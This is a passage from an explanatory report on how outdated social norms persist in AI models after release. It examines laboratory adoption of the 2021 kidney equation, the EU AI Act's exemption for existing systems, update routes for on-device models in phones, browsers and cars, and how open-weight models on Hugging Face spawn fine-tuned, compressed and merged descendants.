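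*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* argues that the same estimate from the 2009 equation meant nearly the same measured kidney function in Black and non-Black patients, and that this is no longer true with the 2021 equation. It also objects that the push for immediate adoption left no room for debate. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* (2026) found that, in a European population, the new equation increased the share of African Surinamese and Ghanaian participants classified as having chronic kidney disease and reduced it among people of non-African descent. The two equations still agreed on about 99% of classifications.

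### How long the old equations lasted

The new equation came out in September 2021. The College of American Pathologists surveyed laboratories the following March, and 76.9% knew about it, according to ARUP Laboratories, whose staff helped run the survey. Only about 30% had adopted it. Bonislawski (2022) reported that more than half of the others were unsure when they would adopt it.

| Date | What the figure counts | Share using the 2021 equation |
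|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Laboratories in the survey | About 30% |
| October 2022 | Recent laboratory reports in a large database of patient records | 70% |
| 2023 | Laboratories in an updated survey | 65.8% |

The October figure, from *Retaining Race*, is higher because big laboratories adopted the new equation early. Labcorp and Quest Diagnostics, which together handle over 40% of American tests, switched in February and July 2022. The health service for military veterans and the national transplant network also required the new equation that year. Most patients therefore got the new equation before most laboratories adopted it.

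*The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* reports the 2023 figure, which means that about a third of the surveyed laboratories had not switched up to two years after publication. It is less clear when the last ones switched. The National Kidney Foundation of Michigan's *Laboratory Communication Template* (2026), a model letter for laboratories to announce changes to their kidney tests, suggests that some were still updating their tests in April 2026, though not necessarily this equation.

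An earlier replacement took much longer. The 1999 equation was still one of the two most used in the United States when laboratory organisations endorsed the 2021 version, according to CAP Today's *Pathology, lab organizations endorse use of CKD-EPI 2021 race-free equations*. A successor to the 1999 equation had existed since 2009.

Replacing the kidney equation was probably easier than correcting a language model would be. Anyone could see the equation's race factor, a respected task force recommended a specific replacement, and laboratories could compare the two results for any patient. A language model has no single number for its assumptions about families or work, and no task force publishes replacements for them. But the developer of a hosted model can update it for every customer at once, while each laboratory had to switch separately.

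The case is weaker evidence about regulation, because the adoption figures don't show whether approval rules held laboratories back or whether the cause was cost, slow software suppliers or doubts about the new equation. But if a manufacturer trained the model in a locked device on records with estimates from the pre-2021 equation, the model may have learned to associate a given estimate with the wrong level of risk for Black patients. It would keep that association even after the hospital's laboratory adopted the new equation.

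### The European rule for older high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act creates a different reason not to change a system, one that applies well beyond medicine. The Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed those duties. They now begin on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

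Article 111(2) of the European Union's AI Act exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market or in service when the duties begin. A system loses the exemption if it later undergoes "significant changes" in its design. The cutoff was August 2, 2026, until an amendment postponed it by at least sixteen months, giving makers more time to release exempt systems.

The Act's outright bans apply to every system, whatever its age. Makers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the system never changes. By then, the newest training data in a benefits office's model with a cutoff of January 2026 would be four and a half years old. Private companies have no such deadline. A hiring system released in November 2027 can stay exempt for as long as a private employer uses it without significant changes, while an identical one released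 in January 2028 must meet all the requirements.

The Act's preamble treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". The Act defines the latter as a change that the maker didn't plan for in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the maker did plan for need no new assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed such a plan has to be. An exempt system may never have had an assessment under the Act, so it is unclear whether its maker could rely on a plan at all.

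### Incentives and legal certainty

Suppose the maker of the exempt hiring system learns in 2030 that the system marks down applicants with career breaks, which most employers by then consider normal. Retraining the model would cost €100,000. If that counts as a significant change, the maker would also have to spend €300,000 on documentation, testing and assessment (both figures are invented). Leaving the model unchanged would cost nothing extra. The maker of the January 2028 system has already paid for most of this work, although that system may also need a new assessment. The exemption therefore gives the maker of the less scrutinized system a stronger incentive to leave old norms in place.

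This incentive probably matters more for norms than for accuracy. Customers pay for a system that finds better candidates, so a large gain in accuracy may justify the cost of compliance. They are less likely to pay for newer norms they haven't asked for. The maker might instead add a simple rule to ignore career breaks, hoping that such a small change won't end the exemption. That could work well, or the model might keep marking down the same people because of other details in their applications.

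The case for the exemption rests on legal certainty. A company that released a lawful system could not have designed it for requirements that did not yet apply, and it may not have kept the training data records that those requirements call for. Its customers also relied on the system being lawful when they bought it. If every older system had to comply on the same day, makers might withdraw useful ones, and assessors might not keep up with the rest. A significant redesign is a sensible time to impose the new duties because the maker is already rebuilding and testing the system. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and product liability, continue to apply to exempt systems.

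These are good reasons for a long transition but weaker reasons for an exemption with no end date. Public authorities also rely on older systems, and lawmakers still gave them a deadline. A later deadline for private companies would respect the same concerns. Lawmakers could also let makers correct an outdated norm without losing the exemption if they publish test results from before and after the change. That would remove the penalty for updating, though some makers would no doubt describe a much larger redesign as a correction.

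If the exempt hiring system relies on a hosted model, replacing that model when its provider retires it may count as a significant change. A maker that wants to keep its exemption therefore has a reason to build on a model that nobody can withdraw, such as an open-weight one.

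## Models built into phones, cars and household devices

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but a model stored on a phone or in a car stays there until someone sends a replacement the device can run. Phones and browsers now get new models fairly often. Cars and household appliances stay in use much longer, and their makers seem to publish far less about the models inside them.

### How a new model reaches a device

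A device that runs its own language model keeps the weights in storage, loads some or all of them into memory when the user makes a request, and computes the reply on its own chip. The old weights stay until one of the following happens.

| Route | What has to happen | Who keeps the old model |
|---|---|---|
| System update | The owner installs a new version of the operating system | Owners who decline the update or whose device can't run it |
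| Background download | The device fetches the model separately, over the internet | Owners whose device is offline or no longer qualifies |
| Workshop or manual update | A mechanic or the owner loads new software | Everyone who never arranges it |
| No update | The owner buys another device | Everyone, until the device breaks |

One device can use several of these routes. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) catalogued 1,137 machine-learning files from the software of Apple's phones, tablets, computers and television boxes. Some models are part of the operating system and change only when it does, while others download separately on demand. Owners have little control over the built-in models, because Apple seals the system files and any change to them disappears at the next restart.

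A fully updated phone can contain a model that nobody has retrained across several operating system releases. On an iPhone X running iOS 16.7, Agyemang and colleagues found six files for filtering text messages. Four were byte-for-byte identical to files in iOS 26.1, three major versions later (Apple skipped the numbers 19 to 25). These models are small classifiers that sort messages into types such as promotions and transactions, so they express few social norms.

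### What prevents a replacement

The first obstacle is size. The space a model's weights take up, in gigabytes, is roughly

$$M = \frac{P \times b}{8}$$

where $P$ is the number of weights in billions and $b$ is the number of bits used to store each one. In June 2026, Apple announced two new on-device models, one with 3 billion weights and one with 20 billion. At four bits per weight (a figure chosen for illustration), they would need 1.5 and 10 gigabytes. Many phones couldn't hold 10 gigabytes of weights in memory, so the larger model stays in storage and loads only 1 to 4 billion weights at a time. Even so, Apple offers it only on devices with its most capable chips. Two people who install the same update on the same day can therefore end up with different models. Apple says the two models share a common initial foundation, so their norms may be similar, but it trained them separately after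 that.

When storage runs low, Google's Chrome browser instead deletes Gemini Nano, a small language model that it can download for websites to use in tasks such as proofreading. The download takes up about 4 gigabytes, but Android Authority reported in 2026 that Chrome needs about 20 gigabytes of free space to start it. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser will delete the model for lack of space even while someone is using it. It also deletes the model from a computer that has failed to meet the eligibility criteria for 30 days. An old or crowded computer is therefore more likely to end up with no model than with an outdated one.

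Each update to the AI model in Chrome is a complete new download, because the weights can differ too much between versions for a small patch to work. This matters more for a car with a mobile connection, or none, than for a laptop on home broadband. If a carmaker sent a model of the same size to a million cars, it would have to transfer 4 million gigabytes. The carmaker would also have to test the model on every generation of hardware still on the road. It has already sold those cars, so unless drivers pay a subscription, updating the AI model brings in little money.

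### Add-ons that fit only one model

Apps can also depend on a particular model version. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves without altering the model. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* suggests that app makers consider an adapter, which takes up about 160 megabytes, when the on-device model has to follow a specific style or policy. Each adapter works only with matching versions of the operating system, so app makers had to train another whenever the underlying model changed.

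In June 2026, an app maker asked in the thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* on Apple's developer forum when the tools for training adapters for iOS 27 would appear. The reply was that Apple no longer supports adapters as of that release. Suppose a housing-advice app had used an adapter to keep its letters free of apologies for tenants who work from home. On iOS 27, the app would get a newer model but lose that correction, and its maker would have to try to restore it through written instructions.

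Phones may eventually train personal adapters on their owners' habits, and these too break when the underlying model is upgraded. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19 people's film-tagging habits. In one upgrade, the personal adapter still loaded because the new model had the same structure as the old one, but its accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points and it changed 23% of the answers that the old model had got right.

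Their solution uses the old model as a teacher. The phone runs the old model, with its personal adapter, on stored film descriptions and records the probability it gives each tag. It then trains a new adapter to make the new model's probabilities match, by minimising

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{\ell} p_{\text{old}}(\ell)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}(\ell)}{p_{\text{new}}(\ell)}$$

where $\ell$ runs over the possible tags. The sum is zero only when the two models give every tag the same probability. Accuracy on film tags stayed at its earlier level, and one such transfer took 38 minutes and a fifth of the battery on a OnePlus 15 phone.

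Chen and colleagues tested the method on film tags, product ratings and headlines, which reveal little about social norms. But it would probably also carry outdated norms from an old model into a new one. If the old model usually called a doctor "he", the training would reward the new model for doing the same, whether the habit came from the owner or from text written years earlier. A phone could then have a recent model with some of its predecessor's norms.

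### Who updates Google's and Apple's models

On Android phones, a system service called AICore stores Gemini Nano and manages its updates, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*. App makers don't have to distribute the model themselves. A phone can also get a model without a new version of Android. In 2024, Google prepared the Pixel 8 for Gemini Nano by updating AICore through its app store, 9to5Google reported. The phone's hardware still matters. 9to5Google (2026) reported in April that the next generation, Gemini Nano 4, would launch on new flagship phones later in the year. Older phones may keep receiving updates to an earlier generation, or may get the new one later.

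Chrome checks for a new model each time it starts. It keeps using the old one during the download and then switches without interruption. Google promises regular updates but doesn't say how often they will come or when they will end. Users can turn the feature off, and so can employers on the computers they manage.

Websites that use the model have less control. A user can look up the installed version on an internal Chrome page, but a website's code can't. If the site's programmers write an instruction to correct one version's outdated phrasing, they can't tell which visitors still need it. Chrome's updates keep the model's norms fairly recent, but they change those norms without notice to anyone who depends on them.

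Apple releases new versions of its model with system updates. This gives owners more say over whether the model changes, because those who don't install the updates keep the old one. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* describes one model for iOS 26.0 to 26.3 and another from 26.4. Another new model comes with iOS 27, according to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*. Chen and colleagues count at least three changes between mid-2025 and June 2026, including those in test versions.

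Apple advises app makers to write separate instructions for each model if necessary, so that an app works for people on every version. It also tells them to record the old model's replies before the update, because they can run the old and new models side by side only during the test period. After that, an app maker without an older device can't easily check what the old model writes, although some customers still use it.

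### The age of the model on one iPhone

Apple doesn't appear to publish a knowledge cutoff for its on-device models, so the formula $A = r + i + s$ can give only a minimum age. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report on the models for iOS 26, dates from July 2025, and the training text was presumably older. The model's age on any later day is the number of months since July 2025 plus the unknown number of months between the cutoff and the report.

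Apple released iOS 26.4, with the next model, on March 24, 2026, according to applech2 (2026). The consumer group Which? estimates that smartphones last about five years on average, according to STV News' *Big tech brands selling customers short on security*. The last column of the table assumes that $x$ is six months.

| An iPhone with the iOS 26.0–26.3 model | Minimum age since cutoff | Age if $x$ is six months |
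|---|---|---|
| Owner installs iOS 26.4 on release day | 8 months | 14 months |
| Owner still hasn't updated in December 2026 | 17 months | 23 months |
| Owner never updates and keeps the phone until July 2030 | 60 months | 66 months |

Suppose support for a norm rises by one point a year. If an owner installs a new system every year, the phone's AI model will be about one point behind when it is replaced. If another owner goes five or six years without updating, the model will end up five or six points behind, even if the two phones are identical and were bought on the same day. On these phones, the owner's update habits matter more than the age of the hardware, at least until Apple stops offering new systems for the phone.

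### Devices that depend on a server

Many "smart" products send each request to a hosted language model instead of running one themselves. Since 2024, Volkswagen's IDA voice assistant has passed questions to ChatGPT when it can't answer them itself. A car can therefore be ten years old and still use a model released only a few months earlier. The service's operator decides when to change the model, and the driver doesn't install anything or get a choice.

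These products can fail before their norms become very outdated. Hackaday's *Electronic Waste Graveyard Immortalizes Dead Electronics* (2026) describes a catalogue of dead products kept by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. The catalogue includes Logitech's Harmony Express, a voice-controlled television remote released in April 2019 that lasted until Logitech ended its cloud support in September 2020. In July 2026 a related group, CoPIRG, held a mock funeral in Denver for products that their makers had stopped supporting. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported gravestones for old Kindles, older Nest thermostats and Spotify's Car Thing, a music controller for the dashboard.

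A maker's closure can have the same effect. Embodied, the maker of a talking children's robot called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was shutting down. Moxie needed the company's cloud service to hold a conversation, so families faced losing the robot's main function while its motors and screen still worked. An offline robot would have kept talking, with the norms it had when its maker closed. Parents might well prefer that, and a child attached to the robot almost certainly would.

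A device can also fail because its maker forgot that the model it uses was being retired. A lamp or toy that calls a pinned snapshot stops talking on the shutdown date, unless somebody has changed the model's name in its software or the model's developer redirects its requests, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

A car might answer simple requests with a local model and send harder ones to a server. When the server closes, only the local model remains, so the driver could suddenly switch from a model with current norms to one with outdated norms. It is unclear whether this has happened with a language model. No maker of cars, toys or home robots appears to have published a version history as detailed as Apple's.

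### How long devices last and how long makers support them

In a 2024 survey in Consumer Reports' *When Will Your Smart Appliance Turn Dumb?*, Americans expected a large appliance to last 12 years on average. The longest promise the magazine found for updating an appliance's smart features was five years. Buyers often can't find out what the promise is.

In September and October 2024, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked for the support periods of 184 connected products in 64 categories, from toothbrushes to refrigerators. They spent up to three minutes on each product's page and up to three on a Google search, to imitate an ordinary buyer. The FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) reports that 163 of the pages, or 88.6%, gave neither a support period nor an end date. Searches found the information for 43 of those products,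 but neither method worked for the other 120, or 65% of the 184.

Even a published promise could be wrong, as when one product's page offered "lifetime" support but another page on the manufacturer's site showed that security updates had ended in 2021. The FTC staff didn't read manuals or warranties, so some makers may have disclosed more than the staff could find in a three-minute search. The staff also left out cars, laptops and tablets, which include some of the devices most likely to run a language model.

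British figures from the same year are somewhat better. In January 2024, Which?'s *Big brands leave consumers in the dark over smart product updates* reported that 31% of 224 brands stated how many years of support their products would get. Which? found a clear published policy at 76 of 128 brands (59%) after a disclosure law took effect that April, according to The Independent's *Big tech brands selling customers short on security*. The two samples differ, so the law may not explain the whole increase. No newer survey of this kind seems to be available.

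The starting date of an update promise can matter as much as its length. Miele and Bosch offered ten years of updates from the day a product goes off sale. LG guaranteed many appliances only two years from launch, though it told Which? that some older washing machines still had support. Washing machines last about 11 years, according to an estimate quoted by STV News. If a household device with its own language model lasts that long, and its last update comes after two years with a model already nine months past its cutoff, the model will be nine years and nine months past its cutoff when the owner throws the device away. A norm that gains one point a year will have gained almost ten points since the cutoff.

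That estimate is optimistic, because support usually means security fixes and working features. A maker could fully keep a ten-year support promise without ever replacing the model.

### What nobody has counted

Good evidence shows that people keep using devices after the makers stop supporting them. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (Kang, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found more than 2 million devices in use after their official support had ended. Nearly 300,000 still worked five years after their makers had abandoned the phone apps that control them.

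Kang and colleagues examined Android apps for connected devices. Of the 95,058 they identified, 61,500, or about 65%, were gone from Google's app store or hadn't been updated since March 2023. A hand check found that about a third of the identified apps didn't control a device. If the same error rate holds among the abandoned ones, about 41,000 of those actually control a device. These are counts of apps, not of households, and most of the products probably have no language model.

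No such count appears to exist for old language models on devices. These models are also too new for anyone to have observed one after many years of use. Apple announced its first set of these features in June 2024, so even a phone that has not been updated since then has a model that has been in use for only about two years. The example of a car assistant almost fifteen years past its cutoff is a projection from how long cars last, and carmakers may replace such models more often than in the example.

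App makers could supply some of the missing numbers. An iPhone app can check which version of iOS it is running on, and Apple recommends doing so to choose the right instructions. A popular app could publish the share of its users on each version, which would show roughly how many still have an old model.

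## Old open-weight models and the models made from them

The developer of an open-weight model doesn't know who has copies and can't change them, whereas Apple can replace the model on any phone whose owner installs its updates. People also make new models out of old ones, so a model uploaded last week may reflect norms from text written years earlier.

### Why nobody can recall a release

An open-weight model is a set of files, which many people download from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for anyone to use. Once the volunteer at the advice office has saved the files, her software loads the weights from her own disk, so the assistant can still write letters without an internet connection. The files are also easy to pass on. A model with 8 billion weights stored at four bits each takes up 4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

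Organisations make copies too. Lambert and Brand (2026), who measured the adoption of open language models in *The ATOM Report*, point out that sites other than Hugging Face, such as ModelScope, distribute models and that cloud services may keep their own copies of the weights. If a company downloaded a model once from Hugging Face and installed it on a thousand computers, Hugging Face would count one download, so developers can't tell from its statistics how many copies are in use.

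Some groups specialise in repackaging other developers' models, for example so that they run on a laptop. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face's download records, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues found that three of these groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Each repackaged model has its own page, which the original developer doesn't control.

An old model can also be uploaded again under a new date. Longpre and colleagues ranked the models whose pages were less than a year old in August 2025. Two of the ten most downloaded were copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, and one was labelled as an archive. Deleting the developer's own page would not have affected either copy.

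### How people make new models from old ones

A model made from another is called its descendant. In February 2026, Wei, Kang and colleagues collected the records of 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face for *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026). They identified four main types of descendant from what uploaders had written about each model's origins.

| Method | Models | What happens to the base model's weights | Does newer text go in? |
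|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 243,502 | Further training changes them | Yes, if the new examples are recent |
| Adapter | 270,177 | They stay as they are, and training adds a small set of extra weights | Yes, if the new examples are recent |
| Quantization | 124,908 | Rounding makes them smaller to store | No |
| Merging | 14,455 | A calculation combines them with another model's weights | No |

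Adapters leave the most of the old model intact. A common kind, called LoRA, keeps each matrix of weights $W$ and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows. Training then sets about 65,500 new numbers, while the 16.8 million old ones stay the same. The new numbers can change the outputs a lot on the subjects in the training examples, but there is less reason to expect a change on other subjects. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly.

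Quantization is a form of compression. In its simplest version it replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest multiple of a fixed step $s$:

$$\hat{w} = s \times \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)$$

Compressing a model by rounding its weights moves each weight by at most half a rounding step. This can still change some answers, perhaps more on some subjects than on others, but it adds no training text, so a compressed copy made in 2026 from a model with a 2023 cutoff still has a 2023 cutoff.

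The simplest merge takes a weighted average of two models' weights. The merged model draws only on text its parents were trained on, so it is never more up to date than the newer parent. But its norms don't necessarily lie halfway between the parents' norms, because a model's outputs don't change in proportion to its weights.

Developers can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, a method called knowledge distillation. The small model learns from the larger model's outputs, so an older model's norms can survive even though none of its weights do, as with the personal adapters that Chen and colleagues transferred between phone models.

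### The age of a descendant

The release date of a descendant can hide most of its age. For a model that is $n$ generations removed from its base, the age since the base model's cutoff is

$$A = r + \sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k + s$$

where $r$ is the time from the cutoff to the base model's release, $d_k$ is the wait before generation $k$ appears, and $s$ is the time since the last descendant came out. Suppose a base model comes out nine months after its cutoff. A year later a charity fine-tunes it on letters about repairs, and six months after that a hobbyist compresses the charity's version. The volunteer downloads the compressed version on its first day and uses it for two years. By its release date the model is 24 months old, but most of the text behind it is at least 51 months old. On a norm that gains one point a year, and that the charity's letters never touched, it would be about four points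 behind instead of two.

In *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*, Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023) used a classifier built on a long series of earlier models to sort 2.76 million descriptions of changes to models by type, such as corrections and additions.

| Date | Model | How it was new |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | BERT | Google trained it from scratch |
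| October 2019 | DistilBERT | A smaller model, distilled from BERT |
| Before November 2023 | A classifier for descriptions of software changes | Sarwar and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT |
| Late 2023 | The classifier used in the study | Castaño and colleagues fine-tuned that classifier again |

The last model was new in 2023, but BERT's training text was at least five years old by then. This hardly matters for sorting descriptions of software changes. It could matter if someone used the same method to build a filter for abusive messages about transgender people, because BERT's text predates the entire shift in British opinion on birth certificates. Dong and colleagues found that models of BERT's generation were the most common type in language-technology papers from 14 of the 20 countries and regions that publish the most.

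### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Whether that filter would follow the old norm or the new one depends on how much of the original training is overridden by fine-tuning. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), which mainly tested image classifiers, found that biases from the original training tended to remain after fine-tuning, even when the new data didn't contain them.

*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) tested language models on two classification tasks, including identifying people's occupations from their online biographies. Bias in the fine-tuning data accounted for most of the variation in the finished models' bias. That seems to favour fine-tuning as a remedy, but changing the associations in the fine-tuning data altered the models' behaviour only occasionally, and only in models that had not been pretrained.

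The two studies may differ partly because the models had different tasks. A classifier that chooses between a few labels learns from its examples which label to give, so current examples may do much to update it. A model that writes letters has far more freedom in what it produces. A few hundred examples about broken heating would teach it very little about how to describe a tenant's job, so it would probably keep describing jobs as the base model did.

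The volunteer might try a written instruction instead of fine-tuning. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias after Prompting* that a model's biases can carry over when people adapt it with written instructions. None of the several kinds of instruction they tested for reducing bias worked consistently across models, tasks and demographic groups. An instruction saying that working from home is ordinary is more specific and may well work better, but she would have to read some letters to find out.

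These experiments measured bias and didn't compare a base model and its descendants with public opinion in different years. Open-weight models suit such a test because researchers can still ask them new questions, which they can't do with most retired hosted models. They could give the same survey questions to the base model, a version fine-tuned on something unrelated and a version fine-tuned on recent writing about the norm. If the first two gave the same outdated answers and the third didn't, that would be good evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves old norms in place.

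### How many descendants old models have

Wei and colleagues linked 685,139 models into a network of parents and descendants. The count is incomplete because it relies on uploaders to name the parent, and fewer than a third of all records contained a usable link. The largest connected group had 299,490 models and included BERT and GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The models in this group don't all descend from those two, because a merged model connects its parents' families even if they have no common ancestor.

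Most families branch widely but last few generations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes the family of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 147 members over five generations. IBM's model had 18 direct descendants, 13 of them compressed copies, and only two of the 18 had descendants of their own. But in a dataset of 1.86 million models, Laufer and colleagues also found several families that went down nearly 40 generations. The last model in such a line could be a few days old and still have norms inherited from a base model that its maker has never heard of.

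A corrected version of an old model doesn't necessarily take the old one's place. Wei and colleagues tested how often later developers build on a descendant instead of its parent. For each model that had both a parent and descendants, they counted the new models of the next 90 days and calculated

$$\mathrm{MDI} = \frac{X - Z}{X + Y + Z}$$

where $X$ is the number built on the model but not on its parent, $Z$ the number built on the parent but not on the model, and $Y$ the number built on both. If three new models build on the descendant alone, two on the parent alone and one on both, the index is 1/6, a slight preference for the descendant. Across 29,286 models the average was −0.53, and the largest cluster was close to −1. If a charity fine-tunes an old model towards newer norms, most later developers will therefore probably start again from the uncorrected parent.

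Some of this follows from how the index is calculated. When a popular parent gains 990 other descendants in 90 days and the charity's version gains ten, the index is −0.98, though ten descendants would be a success for most models. The records also leave out steps such as the one from Qwen2 to Qwen3, two generations of a Chinese model family, because Qwen2 isn't listed as Qwen3's parent. Developers who move to a newer generation therefore don't count as having left the old one.

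Lambert and Brand provide better evidence about whether developers stop building on old models. Meta's Llama family was the base for 44% of new descendants in August 2024 and 11% in February 2026, while Qwen's share rose to 69%. Most developers clearly switched. But Llama's share stayed around 10% from May 2025 to March 2026. Meta released few models in that period, so many of those new Llama descendants were probably built on old models.

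Customers who rent open models left Llama much more completely. On OpenRouter, Llama's share of open-model use fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero that August. The figures cover only the ten most used open models each month, so some use surely continued. Even so, an old open model can almost disappear from hosted services while people still make new models from it.

### What download counts can and cannot show

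The most complete data on the use of open models come from Longpre and colleagues, who obtained Hugging Face's weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of all downloads on the site.

Models from before 2023 had a disproportionate number of these downloads. Longpre and colleagues warn that outdated automatic software is responsible, because it keeps loading models that nobody then uses in any meaningful way, so the high count doesn't necessarily mean that many people still use old models. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloaded a small model called OPT-125M during its automated tests.

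To exclude such downloads, they counted only downloads made within a year of the model's creation. This filter suits their study of which developers and countries were gaining influence, because better or more efficient versions usually appear within a year. But it also excludes downloads of older models, which are the most likely to have outdated norms. Suppose a model gets 1,000 downloads a month for four years. The filter keeps 12,000 and drops 36,000. Even if automated software made 90% of the dropped downloads, the other 3,600 would be by people who chose a model that was between one and four years old.

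The filter doesn't remove all old weights either. It uses the date of the model's page, so the new copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 counted as recent, as would a compressed copy of any older model. Dates from the site's early years are also unreliable. According to Laufer and colleagues, Hugging Face began recording creation dates on March 2, 2022, and gave that date to every model already on the site. BERT therefore appears more than three years newer than it is.

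Longpre and colleagues have published a dashboard that shows some results with and without the filter, so anyone can see its effect. That effect would still reflect both test programs and people. Hugging Face could probably do more to separate the two with its internal records, for instance by distinguishing users who fetch the same model every day from those who fetch it once.

*The ATOM Report* counts downloads since each model's release, with no one-year limit. By May 23, 2026, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, released in July 2024, had 152.4 million downloads, more than any other model of its size that Lambert and Brand tracked. The smallest Llama 2 model, from 2023, had 31.2 million. These totals can never fall, so they don't show how many people use either model now. They also count one request from a test program the same as one download that a company uses on a thousand computers.

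### Who maintains an old checkpoint

Few developers return to a model after they publish it. In November 2023, Castaño and colleagues examined more than 380,000 models on Hugging Face and found that 71% had fewer than five recorded changes. The median time between changes was 27 minutes, which suggests that developers make most changes around the day of upload. The researchers classed 83.5% of the models as low-maintenance, and these averaged about 0.6 changes a month.

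Developers normally give a better model its own page on Hugging Face and leave the old model's page alone, so an unchanged page isn't necessarily neglected. But it is often difficult to tell which version of a model is newer. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, found 148 naming styles among 52,227 language models. The site had no official system of version numbers, and the numbers developers chose were often arbitrary.

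Weights can also change without a new name. Ajibode and colleagues found that 40.87% of changes to weight files appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation. The volunteer could download a model with the same name on two computers a month apart and get different norms without knowing it. Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of each page's files, so a user can pin a particular version.

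*When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 open-source projects that use these models through 4,988 releases. Projects changed which models they used in 406 of 2,814 comparisons between one release and the next, or 14%. They changed their ordinary software libraries three times as often. When they changed models, they mostly added new ones and kept the old. Some added a second model only to test the first, because they weren't sure how well the first one worked.

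These were popular projects with regular releases, so less active ones probably change their models even more rarely. The main reasons programmers gave for a change were new functions, inadequate testing, performance, changes by the model's developer and gaps in data handling; outdated norms weren't among them.

*What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found significantly higher turnover on Hugging Face than on the sites that distribute ordinary software libraries. This seems to contradict the finding above, but both can be true if new projects choose new models while existing projects keep the ones they have. Hosted models followed a similar pattern on OpenRouter, but their users eventually have to switch because hosted models have a shutdown date, which open-weight models do not.

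### Notices, gates and removal

Hugging Face lets developers name a newer version in the information attached to an old model, and the old model's page then links to it. This takes almost no effort and helps people who are choosing a model, but it does little for the volunteer, who has no reason to revisit the page now that her assistant works. The program that runs her model could check for newer versions and notify her, though it would need an internet connection.

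A notice on the base model's page also doesn't appear on the pages of its descendants. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's description is, on average, about twice as long as its descendant's. About 30% of descendants had descriptions containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A developer who wrote "this model reflects attitudes before 2023" therefore could not count on anyone repeating it.

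Often nobody could write such a warning accurately. Longpre and colleagues report that, in a sample of leading models, those with openly available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and earlier, but about 39% by 2025. Without that data, outsiders can only estimate how old a model's training text is.

Developers have somewhat more control over gated models, which people can download only after accepting certain conditions or, in some cases, sharing information about themselves. Meta gates its Llama models. A developer that collects contact details could write to everyone who downloaded an old model and recommend a newer one, much as OpenAI emails customers before a shutdown. But gated models accounted for only about 3.6% of downloads in 2025, and the developer wouldn't have contact details for people who got a copy from someone else.

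Licence conditions are a weak substitute. A developer could require everyone who shares the model to pass on a notice about its age, just as Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on Gemma or a descendant to include a copy of the agreement. But Laufer and colleagues found that when a descendant of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often one of two standard licences with no such rule. Across all models, about 15% of descendants had a different licence from their parent, usually a more permissive one.

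The strongest step is to delete the page. Software that fetches the model each time it starts would fail, and its owner would have to choose another model, as happens when a hosted model is retired. New users would also be less likely to find the model. But the volunteer's copy would keep working, and anyone who had saved the files could upload them again. Deletion would also break research that depends on the old model and remove its documentation, so the remaining users would know even less about how old it is. If outdated norms are the only problem, a prominent notice seems better than deletion.

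### Communities that choose their own norms

The developer's lack of control also benefits users, because they can change the model without waiting for the developer. The volunteer can collect a few hundred letters that local tenants approve of and fine-tune her model on them. Other advice offices can then use the result, and keep using it even if the developer loses interest or goes out of business.

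She can also choose norms that the developer wouldn't have chosen. A large company wants one model that is acceptable to customers in many countries, and probably has little reason to learn how people in one town prefer to address a landlord. A religious charity might want more traditional wording than the latest models use, and a youth group might want less traditional wording. Some people may want to keep an old model because they prefer its norms, as many supporters of GPT-4o did. If the model's weights are open, they can keep using it without having to campaign for the developer to keep it available.

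Many people already use models from outside the big companies. In data from Longpre and colleagues, the companies' models fell from about 69% of downloads in 2022 and earlier to 37% in 2025, while models from unaffiliated individuals rose from about 17% to 39%. Models from volunteer groups accounted for almost another 10%.

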